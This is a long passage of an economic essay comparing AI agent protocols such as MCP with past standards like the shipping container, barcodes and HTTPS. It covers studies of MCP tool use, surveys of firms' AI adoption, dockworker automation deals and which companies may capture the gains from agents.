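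The foundation that hosts MCP also concentrates power. Each of its eight top-tier members appoints a representative to the governing board. The second tier shares one seat, and everyone else has none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter. By contrast, ten randomly chosen participants select most leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the main internet protocols. Participants can also petition to remove those leaders. Large companies have a lot of influence there too, because they pay employees to take part.

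Concentrated power could help security. *From TCP/IP to MCP* accepts that a small group might push through protections that a broad community would argue about for years. But the same group could block a protection that hurt its employers, and outsiders could not replace the group.

### Buyers, mandates and good design

| Standard | How fast it spread | Measured effect | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
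| Barcodes | On over 90% of grocery products by 1980; scanners in about 8% of grocery stores by 1984 | Grocery labor productivity up 4.5% | Scanners and stock systems |
| EDI in the car industry | Orders to direct suppliers electronic from about 1990; lower tiers mostly unconnected in the late 1990s | Over $100 saved per Chrysler vehicle | Links to suppliers' own systems |
| Public APIs | Rapid growth from 2005 | Market value up 12.9% after two years | Outside developers |
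| UDDI | Public directory closed in 2006 | No known estimate | Shared meanings and trust |
| HTTPS | Not the default on half of top sites in 2017 | No known estimate of savings | Free certificates and browser warnings |

Pressure from a dominant buyer best explains the speed of adoption in the cases that involve trade between companies. Kmart and Chrysler got their suppliers to adopt barcodes and EDI, and the firms in British Columbia were more willing to adopt the more they depended on the government. But buyers had less power over companies further down the supply chain. Car makers could threaten their direct suppliers, but a spring maker three steps down had a different customer. Suppliers under pressure also did only the minimum that would satisfy the customer, which led to unscanned barcodes and retyped orders.

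Legal mandates have a mixed record. In the 1980s, governments, the European Community, national telephone authorities and large computer makers backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to the internet's protocols, but it lost. By the early 1990s, many of the committees designing OSI were coordinating by email over the internet protocols they meant to replace. The rule requiring federal websites to use HTTPS probably had more effect, but how much is hard to judge because free certificates and browser warnings arrived at about the same time.

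The most abrupt switch took place on January 1, 1983, when the operator of the research network ARPANET permanently disabled its original protocol. That left TCP/IP, published in September 1981, as the only protocol that worked. No government or buyer has that kind of control over the software of thousands of separate firms, but the maker of a popular AI application controls which connections its own product accepts.

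Good design seems to determine which standard survives more than how quickly it spreads. The internet's engineers required working software before they approved a standard. OSI's committees wrote complete specifications first, and the results were so complex that different companies' products had trouble working together. HTTPS was plainly better than HTTP but still took most of two decades to become widespread. It spread when it became free and easy to set up, and when browsers began warning users about sites that lacked it.

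Agent protocols start with some of these advantages. The software is free, AI can do much of the setup, and the largest AI companies already support MCP. A car maker could now require all its suppliers to answer its purchasing agent through A2A, and most would probably comply within a year or two. Some of their agents would check stock records and reply in seconds, but others might just forward the question to the owner's inbox for a person to answer.

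## What agents are connected to and how much work they do

The number of connections is a poor measure of how much work agents do, because a supplier can connect an agent to its ordering system while the business's owner still answers every message. Researchers know most about which connections are available, because many developers publish their MCP servers. Evidence on the use of these connections comes mainly from software companies and surveys, and evidence on their effects comes almost entirely from surveys.

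### Tools that read and tools that act

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute examined 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which is similar to a bookmark, and took the remaining servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The first search produced 73,338 candidates, but many were duplicates, unrelated code or servers that didn't describe their tools.

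An AI model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning checked 100 items each and agreed with the model's classification 81 percent of the time.

Action tools made up 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 and 65 percent in February 2026. (*How are AI Agents used?*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, gives the starting share as 24 percent, but the paper uses 27 throughout.) On servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent.

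Much of this growth came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools, which work on many websites or programs instead of one service, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* attributes the popularity of browser tools partly to the number of services that lack a usable API, which leaves people to work through the screen. But several engineers told Orosz and Nilsson (2025), in *Building MCP servers in the real world*, that programmers also use browser tools to test websites they are building. Some of the growth may therefore come from software development rather than office work done through a screen.

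The 65 percent figure measures what agents could do with the servers people installed, not how much of their time agents spend acting. Stein had no record of which tools agents called, so the study treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 15 tools that click or type and 5 that read the page, 100 downloads count as 1,500 uses of action tools and 500 of perception tools, even if every agent only read pages.

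Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together had 18 percent of the tools and 5 percent of the downloads. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data, which mostly covers programs that developers install themselves and leaves out, for example, the ready-made connectors in Claude's app. In Smithery's figures, which include servers that run over the internet, IT's share of use was lower, at 80 percent.

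The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and AI helped write many of them. Stein found signs of AI help in 6 percent of new servers in January 2025, 55 percent in January 2026 and 62 percent in February. These are probably underestimates, because the method detects only explicit traces, such as a coding agent credited as co-author. Agents can evidently do much of the connecting work themselves. But a server that took an afternoon to build with AI help is weaker evidence of demand than one that took a programmer a month.

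### How few tools finish a job

In May 2026, the AI company Cohere collected an even larger set of 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers in seven public directories. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) measures how many of them can do a work task from start to finish, using the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. For each tool, the researchers found the closest O\*NET task and had a language model judge whether the tool carries it out. A tool fails if it only gives information to a person, or if it handles one step of a process that a person still coordinates.

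Only 2.6 percent of the tools passed, or about 18,000. They covered 1,380 tasks, about 15 percent of those that software could perform. Of the 15 tasks that software could perform for graphic designers, 11 had matching tools, but more than a thousand of those tools matched the single task of generating new images with software.

The test is strict because it applies to each tool alone. The furniture maker's get_invoice tool would fail, since looking up an invoice doesn't settle a dispute. A tool for holding a payment would probably fail too. An agent with both tools might settle the dispute, so 2.6 percent is not the share of work agents can do.

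Cohere's study of the tools that failed supports this. Cohere grouped them into 1,136 categories of work, of which 693 were parts of familiar tasks that O\*NET describes only as a whole. Another 411 combined several tasks or cut across them. Only 35 covered work with no counterpart in O\*NET, mostly managing agents, such as choosing their synthetic voices or deciding whether to trust them. Many other tools exist only to let agents register, find and identify one another.

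Cohere calls 2.6 percent a floor because its data leaves out the servers that companies build for internal use. Adding those servers could only raise the number of tools that pass, but the percentage could rise or fall because the total number of tools would also grow. If there were 300,000 private tools and 10 percent of them passed, the overall share would rise to 4.8 percent, while if only 1 percent passed, it would fall to 2.1 percent.

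Cohere thinks a high pass rate is more plausible, because internal servers probably handle more of the back-office processes that O\*NET describes. But many of the internal servers that Orosz and Nilsson's engineers described only look things up, so they would fail the test. The language model may also have passed some tools that don't complete the task.

Of the 923 occupations in the database, 419 had no tools. Many of these presumably involve little computer work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matched agent skills, which are packaged instructions, from GitHub to O\*NET tasks. The skills spanned nearly the full range of 748 occupations, although most came from technically skilled early adopters. Skills may have spread more widely than tools because writing instructions for a job is much easier than building a working connection to the systems it uses.

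Developers have mostly built tools where earlier research suggested AI could help. That research scored tasks by whether a language model, with suitable software, could at least halve the time they take. Across 178 occupations, these scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the tools available, which means they account for about 29 percent of the variation in tools between occupations. In 65 occupations with survey data, experts' opinions of what AI could do also predicted where tools existed, but workers' opinions of what they wanted automated did not.

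### Routine tasks and specialized ones

Automating the same share of tasks in two jobs can have very different results. Cohere gives the example of accounting and inventory clerks. When offices computerized, machines could take over about the same share of each job, but accounting clerks' pay rose and inventory clerks' pay fell because the tasks left to them were different.

Cohere applied this idea to agents, using a measure adapted from economists' earlier work. The measure scores the expertise each task requires, then calculates how a job's average score would change if agents took over every task with a matching tool. Suppose a job has four equally important tasks with scores of 2, 3, 5 and 6, for an average of 4. If agents take over the easiest task, the average for the rest rises to 4.7, and the job becomes more specialized. If they take over the hardest, the average falls to 3.3, and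 more people could do the remaining work.

In healthcare and computing, developers had built more tools for specialized tasks than for routine ones. In legal, production and sales jobs, most of the tools were for routine tasks. These two patterns roughly cancelled out across the 178 occupations, and the number of tools for an occupation did not predict which kind of task they covered.

Cohere suggests that specialized work is hard to automate when it is physical or depends on dealing with people, and easier when experts already do it in software. Biostatisticians fit this explanation, since 82 tools matched their occupation. The result for computing is based on 30 occupations, but the one for healthcare practitioners on only five. Developers may also have written tools for specialized computing tasks because they know those tasks. The calculation also assumes that employers use the tools,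 and the directories cannot show whether they do.

### What companies' own records show

Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking software Jira, has released some of the best figures on use. They include totals, unlike the growth multiple for ChatGPT's tool calls. Less than six months after the general release of its MCP server, Atlassian counted more than 5 million tool calls every working day and over a million users a month. Assuming 21 working days a month, that is about 105 calls per user each month, or five per working day. One request often takes several calls, so the average user may make only one or two requests a day.

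Nearly a third of the calls wrote data, such as a new task or a change of status. That is about half the share Stein's download figures might suggest. The two sources cover different software, but we would expect this gap if agents that can act still spend most of their time reading.

Atlassian's users are also more varied than the people who download MCP servers. About 44 percent are not on software teams, and more than half come from its enterprise customers. Atlassian benefits when its service looks popular, and its figures don't show how many of the agents' changes a person later corrected.

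Most of the other evidence on use comes from people who build servers. Orosz and Nilsson collected accounts from 46 engineers in late 2025 and interviewed Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a popular kit for writing MCP servers. Lowin estimated that perhaps ten public servers are heavily used, while a "massive long tail" has almost no users. This agrees with the download rankings, in which ten servers had 65 percent of installs. But Lowin also saw many companies building servers for their own staff, who used them heavily. In this account, the typical user wants to query the company's own data.

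The engineers' examples are mostly modest. At the travel company GetYourGuide, customer service staff use an MCP server to check how many people a booking covers and whether it has had any refunds. An electric aircraft company was building one to extract documents from an old Siemens system that other software could hardly access. A government software supplier made one that searches old code for similar problems.

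A company that builds a server for internal use usually controls the AI application too, which makes building the server easier. For example, most AI applications at the time didn't support confirmation requests in the middle of a call. A bank could still use these requests on its internal server if it chose an application that supported them. A payment company with a public server had to leave them out, or the conversation would break for many customers.

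This pattern resembles the container's first ten years, when each shipping line ran its own closed system. A firm with an internal MCP server gets free software kits and a choice of AI applications even if no other firm adopts the protocol. Heavy internal use is therefore good evidence that MCP is convenient, but poor evidence for the network effect between firms that the hopeful view predicts. The account also relies heavily on Lowin, whose company sells software in this market, and it includes no count of internal calls.

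### How many firms and workers use AI

Surveys cover more than software companies, but most ask about AI in general, so a firm counts as a user if its staff ask a chatbot to improve their emails. Estimates of how many firms use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) attributes the gap to differences in whom the surveys asked and what they counted as adoption.

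| Source | Share of firms | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, October 2026 | 24.6% | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | Paid for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% | Executive says the firm actively uses AI |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondent says the organization regularly uses AI in at least one function |

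*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents, 36 percent of whom worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's figure covers only the US businesses in its payment records. The Census Bureau gives a five-person shop the same weight as a bank, which lowers its figure.

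The Census survey is the best guide to AI use at ordinary American firms, although only about 10 percent of businesses contacted for its detailed AI questions replied. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the same series rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

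Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, when the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In Willison's averages of the results before that change, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

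In McKinsey's survey, the share of organizations scaling up agents in at least one business function rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with revenue of at least $1 billion. It stayed at 22 percent among smaller organizations. Connecting an agent became much easier over that year, so the smaller firms' share should probably have risen if connections had been their main obstacle. Large firms can spread the cost of setting up agents over more work, much as large exporters could with containers.

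Even firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which draws on detailed Census Bureau questions, found that 57 percent of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common, so the furniture maker's dispute over hinges is in an area where few firms use AI.

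Many employees also make little use of the AI their employers provide. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 49 percent of US employees said in August that their organization had integrated AI. Only 32 percent of employees used it at least a few times a week, and 16 percent used it daily. Daily use was 44 percent in the technology industry but no more than 17 percent in seven of the ten industries Gallup covered.

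### Gains for workers, less for firms

Workers report larger benefits for themselves than for their organizations. In the McKinsey survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organization's profit before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier. Gallup found a similar gap in May 2026. Among employees whose organizations had adopted AI, 65 percent said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

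The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported even less change. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Most of that period came before agents were in wide use, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of agents. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which would be useful but much smaller than the container's effect on dock work.

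Few firms have replaced workers with AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and that AI had reduced employment at 2 percent of firms. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

About 6 percent of respondents in the McKinsey survey credited AI with at least 5 percent of their organization's profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits the view that firms must redesign their work before they benefit from AI, but the group had only 92 people, and they estimated AI's contribution to profit themselves. Firms that were already doing well may also have had more money to spend on redesign.

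The productivity J-curve could explain weak profits at firms that are redesigning work around AI, but it is a poor explanation for most others, which have not started. DesignRush's *42% of Enterprises Say They're AI Ready, but Agents Hit Dead Ends* cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 leaders in which 84 percent of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI.

Connections may still affect the size of the benefit. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports larger gains where AI fits well into existing systems. But employers with well-integrated AI may also be better managed, and Gallup also found larger gains where managers were supportive.

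### What firms say holds agents back

Several surveys have asked firms about obstacles. Deloitte asked leaders what hindered the use of agents across their organizations. PYMNTS (2026), which covers business and payments, asked executives what limited AI's performance. A survey reported by IT Brief UK asked for the top three barriers to putting agents into regular use. Jitterbit (2026), which sells software for connecting business systems, surveyed firms trying to automate whole processes.

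| Survey | Most cited obstacle | Where integration ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Lack of unified, accessible data, 72% | Third, 67% |
| PYMNTS, any obstacle | Data quality, 63% | Outside the top three |
| PYMNTS, biggest obstacle | Integration, 19% | First |
| IT Brief UK | Data quality and trust, 75.9% | Not listed separately; immature tools, 19.5% |
| Jitterbit | Integration, nearly two thirds | First |

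Data problems rank first in three of the five rows. Integration ranks first in the other two, a survey by a company that sells integration and a PYMNTS survey that asked executives to name only one obstacle. In the PYMNTS survey, 81 percent named something other than integration, so making every connection free would still leave most of these executives with what they consider their biggest problem.

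"Integration" also covers more than interfaces. Jitterbit's category includes data silos, where one department keeps information that others can't reach. PYMNTS grouped existing systems with workflows when it asked about fitting AI into them. An MCP server could give the furniture maker's agent access to the purchasing department's records, but it wouldn't stop the department from listing the same hinge under three names. None of these surveys covered the lack of a common protocol separately. Immature tools may be the closest category, and fewer than one in five respondents chose it.

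DesignRush also quotes figures from MuleSoft, another company that sells integration software. The average organization in MuleSoft's survey had 957 applications, and only 27 percent of them were connected. Many of the roughly 700 unconnected applications may have no data that another system needs, so the lack of connections may be a smaller obstacle than it appears.

Deloitte's survey results on readiness point more towards reorganization. In the survey, 48 percent of leaders considered their technology infrastructure ready for agents, but only 21 percent considered their business processes ready, the lowest share among the seven areas covered.

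The interface therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle for popular online software, which has many servers, most of them unused. It remains a larger problem for old internal systems like the one at the aircraft company. For those, a firm may need to build the connection, clean up the data and decide who can use it before the agent does anything useful. Surveys can't easily separate these tasks, and executives who have not yet tried to connect an old system may underestimate the work.

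### From tool calls to finished work

No public dataset tracks an agent's work from the first tool call to its effect on a firm's costs. Suppose the furniture maker's agent makes 2,000 tool calls in a month while handling 200 invoice disputes. It settles 120 correctly, passes 60 to the clerk and closes 20 wrongly. If a dispute normally takes the clerk 15 minutes, the 120 correct settlements save 30 hours. If each mistake adds an hour to the clerk's work, the net saving is 10 hours, before paying for the AI model. A company like Atlassian could count the 2,000 calls, and a survey could record that the furniture maker uses agents, but neither would measure the 10 hours saved.

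Work that agents do between companies is even harder to measure. The Linux Foundation counts organizations that support A2A, but nobody publishes how many tasks one firm's agents complete for another's. The number of private MCP servers and the share of their calls that lead to a finished job are also unknown.

To measure what a common protocol adds, researchers would need to compare firms that connect agents through MCP with similar firms whose agents use custom code or the screen interface. They would need each firm's labor costs, error rates and output from before and after it connected its agents. The Chrysler study drew on about ten years of such records, but MCP has existed for only two years.

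## Who gained from the container and who may gain from agents

New York's dockworkers handled more than twice as much cargo per hour in 1975 as in 1966, but payments to the workers used up most of the savings, and importers received little of the money for years. The writer Sangeet Paul Choudary thinks that who gets the gains matters more than how large they are. In *Reshuffle* (2025), his book on AI and business, he argues that the container's main effect was to change which ports, companies and countries held power over trade, and he expects AI to shift power in office work in the same way.

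### Choudary's argument

In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Choudary describes a chain of effects from the container. At first, most people noticed only that cranes replaced gangs of dockworkers and ports sped up. But faster ports were of limited use while trains and trucks still delayed goods. The larger change came when ships, trains and trucks all accepted the same box, which made deliveries reliable enough for manufacturers to buy parts from distant suppliers. Companies began to compete over single components, and middlemen became less important because factories needed smaller stocks.

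Power shifted as production moved. Choudary's main example is Singapore, which he says recognized early that reliable transfers between ships, trains and trucks would decide where trade went, and invested heavily in them. Bangkok kept upgrading its port for the old kind of trade. Liverpool did not embrace the container, and lost its traditional port business and its factories. Choudary concludes that a new technology lets people redesign a whole system, and that the redesign creates new positions from which somebody can charge everyone else. The same change therefore increases the total gains and determines who gets the largest shares.

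This argument requires only that transport became more reliable and that there were a few parties the others had to deal with, so it would hold even if the container had never lowered freight rates. It also fits the order of events, since deliveries got faster and trade grew well before US freight rates fell.

Choudary's examples are less convincing. He credits the container with allowing Intel and AMD to compete over computer chips, but chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air. Singapore had been a major trading port since the nineteenth century, so it was not the "village" he describes. It also lies on one of the world's busiest sea routes, and its government worked hard to attract foreign manufacturers. Three ports chosen after their outcomes were known cannot show how much investing in containers contributed to those outcomes. A fair test would include ports that made the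 same investment and failed.

Choudary makes a separate forecast about AI. In a review of the book, also titled *Reshuffle*, qiyanjun summarizes the forecast in terms of three things that customers pay for: scarce expertise, someone to bear a risk, and someone to coordinate the work. AI makes expertise cheap, so Choudary expects income to move to whoever bears the risk or coordinates the work. A law firm that drafts contracts twice as fast may see its fees halve, but a firm that guarantees the contract or runs the whole deal can still charge for that. The review also describes a struggle between companies and their software suppliers, in which the supplier of an AI tool may take more than the tool saves.

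None of this follows from the history of the container. Container shipping depended on everyone accepting one box. Choudary expects AI to coordinate companies without any prior agreement among them, according to the consultant Jeff Towson's article on the book. If so, AI might not create the same kinds of bottleneck. The container's history is a good reason to ask who will control the new system, but we can't use it to predict who will gain.

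### What dockworkers got for changing the rules

The Port of New York and New Jersey had 35,000 longshoremen in the 1950s. Decades later it had 3,500, according to the news site Capital & Main. The container cannot have caused the whole drop, because the port's register listed only about 24,600 longshoremen and checkers in 1963, three years before the first transatlantic container services.

On the Pacific coast, the union negotiated compensation for the change before most of it had happened. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods and use labor-saving devices. They no longer had to hire men they didn't need, or have longshoremen set cargo down and pick it up again just to satisfy the rules. A gang for ordinary loose cargo still needed at least eight men, including four in the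 ship's hold. But if the union disagreed about how many men a new method required, the employer's number applied and the men had to keep working until the dispute was decided.

In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million already collected, the fund came to $29 million. It paid for retirement and other benefits and guaranteed a minimum weekly income to men whose hours fell because of the new methods. The guarantee covered only fully registered longshoremen and clerks, not casual workers. It did not apply when a weak economy reduced the work, and the payments shrank if the fund ran short. A strike that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, one day's share of the employers' annual payment.

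The union had agreed to a fixed sum when nobody knew how much the container would save. Employers would keep any savings above that sum, which may help explain why labor costs fell further on the Pacific coast than in New York.

New York's dockworkers tied their share more closely to the cargo. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a "container royalty", first negotiated in 1960, that shippers still pay on each ton. From 1966, a guaranteed annual income paid eligible men for at least 1,600 hours a year whether or not there was work, and a later contract raised this to a full working year of 2,080 hours. Importers could not easily escape these costs by using another port, because employers elsewhere on the North Atlantic coast had generally adopted New York's terms since 1934, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *North Atlantic Longshoremen,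 1934-71* (1972). Bridgman's finding that ports had market power rests partly on this kind of unity.

The East and Gulf Coast union still has that power. In October 2024 its members struck for three days and shut down container shipping on both coasts. The contract they won raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, according to Fortune (2025). It also bans equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers need the union's agreement to introduce other new technology, and if the two sides can't agree, the question goes to arbitration. Employers must also consult the union much further in advance of buying equipment or software, Supply Chain Dive reports.

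Partial automation can continue under these terms. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes make part of each movement by themselves, while workers lift and place the containers by video. One worker can look after several cranes. The contract requires one extra job for each such crane, but in New Jersey those jobs will be in maintenance. Labor Notes points out that the port will still need less labor than it would without the technology.

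Pacific coast employers have more freedom to automate. Their current contract contains almost the same language on labor-saving devices as the 1960 agreement, and the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) says an arbitrator has upheld that language. At one terminal in Long Beach, driverless trucks and automatic cranes move containers. Both unions could close their ports, but the Pacific coast union gave up far more control over how the work is done.

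Philip Greenspun draws a harsher lesson on his blog from Levinson's history of the container, which he read with AI in mind. He argues that union members captured a huge share of the expected profits while non-union workers got nothing. Future workers lost too, in his view, because the benefits went only to people who already had the jobs. The 1960 agreement supports much of this. Its guarantee was for longshoremen and clerks registered at the time, "minus attrition", so the number of people it covered fell as they left.

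### Ports that grew and cities that didn't

Manhattan had the largest port in the world in 1956 and now has no freight port. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) studied how American counties changed as trade moved to container ports. A simple comparison of counties with and without container ports would be misleading, since a port might have switched to containers because its region was already growing.

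Brooks and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing ports by how deep they were before containers arrived. Container ships sit much lower in the water than the ships they replaced, so a naturally deep harbor cost less to convert. The researchers counted only depth beyond what earlier ships could use. That extra depth should have given a port no advantage in the 1950s, so later differences in growth between deeper and shallower ports are more likely to come from the container.

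From 1950 to 2010, the population of counties within 100 kilometers of a container port grew by an additional 70 percent, or about 0.9 percent a year. The effect faded with distance and disappeared beyond roughly 300 kilometers. Employment also grew, but by less, and wages did not change substantially before adjusting for prices.

People near the new ports therefore had more jobs to choose from but did not earn noticeably more. In the theory Brooks and colleagues use, easier trade attracts newcomers until higher land prices cancel out the benefit of moving there. The lasting gains would then go to people who already owned land near the port. Some newcomers would otherwise have lived in another county, so the 70 percent is not a gain for the country as a whole.

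The growth was concentrated in counties that started with few people and few factories. A container terminal needs a lot of land for cranes, trucks and stacked boxes, and land was cheap in these counties but expensive in Manhattan. Greenspun says the container let factories leave New York because they now needed only a railway line to the new port at Elizabeth, New Jersey. But the city was already losing its share of the region's factory jobs, so the container may have hastened the decline but did not start it. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, puts the city's share at 56 percent in 1953, 54 percent in 1960 and less than half by 1966.

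*All Aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2020), a study of cities around the world from 1950 to 1990, found that gaining more shipping had no clear effect on a city's population, on average. It too used natural depth to identify cities suited to container ships. Shipping grew sharply in the deeper ports, though less where land was scarce.

Ducruet and colleagues attribute this to the drawbacks of hosting a port. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam take up more than 30 percent of their metropolitan areas. On some stretches of highway in Los Angeles, 85 percent of the trucks are port traffic. In Hong Kong, ships and related activity produce more than half the sulphur dioxide pollution. These drawbacks can cancel out the benefit of being close to foreign markets.

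The two results can both be right. Ducruet and colleagues studied the cities that contained the ports, and included only places with more than 100,000 people. Brooks and colleagues studied a much wider area and found most of the growth in places that had been sparsely populated. A town 50 kilometers from a port can ship its goods cheaply without giving up a third of its land.

Ducruet and colleagues also estimated that the container raised global welfare by 3.23 percent, after subtracting the value of the land that ports used up. They then simulated a large program of investment in other countries' ports, similar to China's "Maritime Silk Road". In the simulation, Singapore lost about half its shipping, but its economy grew by 1 percent because land and workers moved from the port into more productive businesses.

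This complicates Choudary's main example. Singapore may well have grown rich partly through its port, but the model suggests that it could now gain by doing less shipping. Yet its government is backing a new port at Tuas, which the Singapore Economic Development Board says will be able to handle 65 million twenty-foot containers a year when it is finished in 2040. The simulation starts from 1990 data and covers only some of what a government might care about, such as not depending on another country's port.

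### The early leaders

Most of the early leaders in container shipping lost their position. Sea-Land and Matson dominated US container traffic in 1965, but Sea-Land then passed through several owners, and the Danish line Maersk bought its international business in 1999. Sea-Land's founder, McLean, went on to buy another carrier, United States Lines, which went bankrupt in 1986. Matson still serves Hawaii, protected by a US law that keeps foreign ships off domestic routes. Greenspun observes that all the early leaders were American and that the United States now plays little part in building or operating container ships.

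The standard probably contributed to this. Once every port could handle the same boxes, a new shipping line could lease containers, order ships from any yard and compete for Sea-Land's customers. Sea-Land had also released its patent on the corner fitting, so it could not charge rivals for using it.

Ports cannot copy one another so easily, because they cannot simply buy a deep harbor. Even so, Brooks and colleagues found that only two of the ten largest US ports in 1955, Los Angeles and Norfolk, Virginia, were still in the top ten in recent years. Two of the others, Manhattan and Newport News, never converted to containers. But 21 of the 25 largest ports today were already in the top 25, so most of the changes were among ports that already had substantial trade.

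Being early was not enough to keep a lead. Matson also had a legal barrier against competitors, and the successful ports had deep water and room to expand. An AI company that introduces a popular protocol is in some ways more like Sea-Land than like Matson or those ports. Anthropic gave MCP away and moved it to a foundation, so it can profit from the protocol only through other things it sells.

### Who could charge for an agent's work

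Suppose the furniture maker's agent saves a clerk ten hours a month on 200 invoice disputes, which is worth $300 at $30 an hour. If computing costs $0.15 per dispute, or $30 in total, $270 is left. Who gets it depends on how many vendors compete and who controls access to the invoices. If several vendors offer equally good agents, competition should keep the price not far above $30, and the furniture maker gets most of the saving. If only one vendor's agent can read the invoices, that vendor might charge $250 and leave the furniture maker with $50. The furniture maker could also end up with $50 if the price of agents stays near $30 but the company that stores the invoices charges $220 for access.

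Tim O'Reilly, founder of the publisher O'Reilly Media, has worked on this problem with the economist Ilan Strauss since 2024. He thinks protocols shape markets as well as carry messages. Before MCP, the AI companies seemed to be competing to own a single dominant platform, as Microsoft had with Windows. A shared protocol let a service work with any model, and the market began to look more like the web, where many companies could succeed.

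But the web also shows how control can return. O'Reilly and Strauss had earlier studied Google and Amazon with the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Both companies succeeded by showing users the results that suited them best. Later, in O'Reilly's account, they put worse, paid-for results on top to increase their profits. Anyone could still publish a website using the web's open protocols, but the power lay in choosing which sites people saw.

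The owner of a popular agent application could gain the same power. O'Reilly asks who decides whether ChatGPT shows a traveler an offer from Booking.com or from Airbnb. OpenAI says commercial considerations play no part, which O'Reilly finds hard to accept. Such a bias might be even harder to notice in an agent than on a search page, because a user who asks the agent to book a hotel may never see the alternatives. The furniture maker has reason to worry about such a bias when it looks for a new supplier, but much less when its agent questions the supplier that sent the hinges.

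Companies that run directories or payment systems for agents could also profit by charging for access. O'Reilly recalls that Network Solutions, which ran the early registry of internet domain names, planned to give it up when the US government stopped paying for it, but then realized it could charge people for names. Registration became a big business for a while and is now routine. A registry of agents could follow the same path, but several groups are still competing to build one, and none of the proposed ways of charging for individual MCP calls had caught on when O'Reilly wrote. A payment company would have more power over sellers if they trusted only its proof that a customer had approved a purchase.

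Companies that hold data already use their position to limit other companies' access to it. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of its workplace messaging service, Slack, to stop other companies from copying customers' messages in bulk and keeping them. Search products such as Glean had relied on such copies to let staff search all of a firm's records at once. Commercial apps that Slack has not approved for its marketplace can now request a channel's history only once a minute and get at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, reading an archive of 10 million messages would take about 15 months.

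Slack has since introduced its own MCP server, which lets approved agents search messages on demand. Salesforce thus supports the open protocol but still controls what agents can access through it on Slack. It has a reason to protect its customers' private messages, but it also sells agents that compete with the products it restricted. Customers cannot give another company's agent their whole archive through Slack's ordinary interface, even though they wrote the messages.

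In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should be able to do what the customer may do. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary order against the agent, reasoning that the customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

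Amazon has legitimate worries about security and mistaken orders. It also earns money from advertisements in its search results, which an agent can ignore. The judge's reasoning, if other courts accept it, would weaken the view that agents don't need interfaces made for them, because an agent may be able to use a website but have no legal right to.

O'Reilly suggests that owners could gain more from charging agents than from blocking them. Music companies once demanded that YouTube remove videos that used their songs without permission. YouTube offered to share the advertising revenue instead, and the music companies, the video makers and YouTube all earned money. An MCP server could similarly list a price and offer more tools to paying customers. O'Reilly's company would benefit from such a market because it would like to sell its expert knowledge to agents. The YouTube deal depended on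 a system that could recognize songs, and it is harder to recognize that an agent's answer drew on a particular Slack message.

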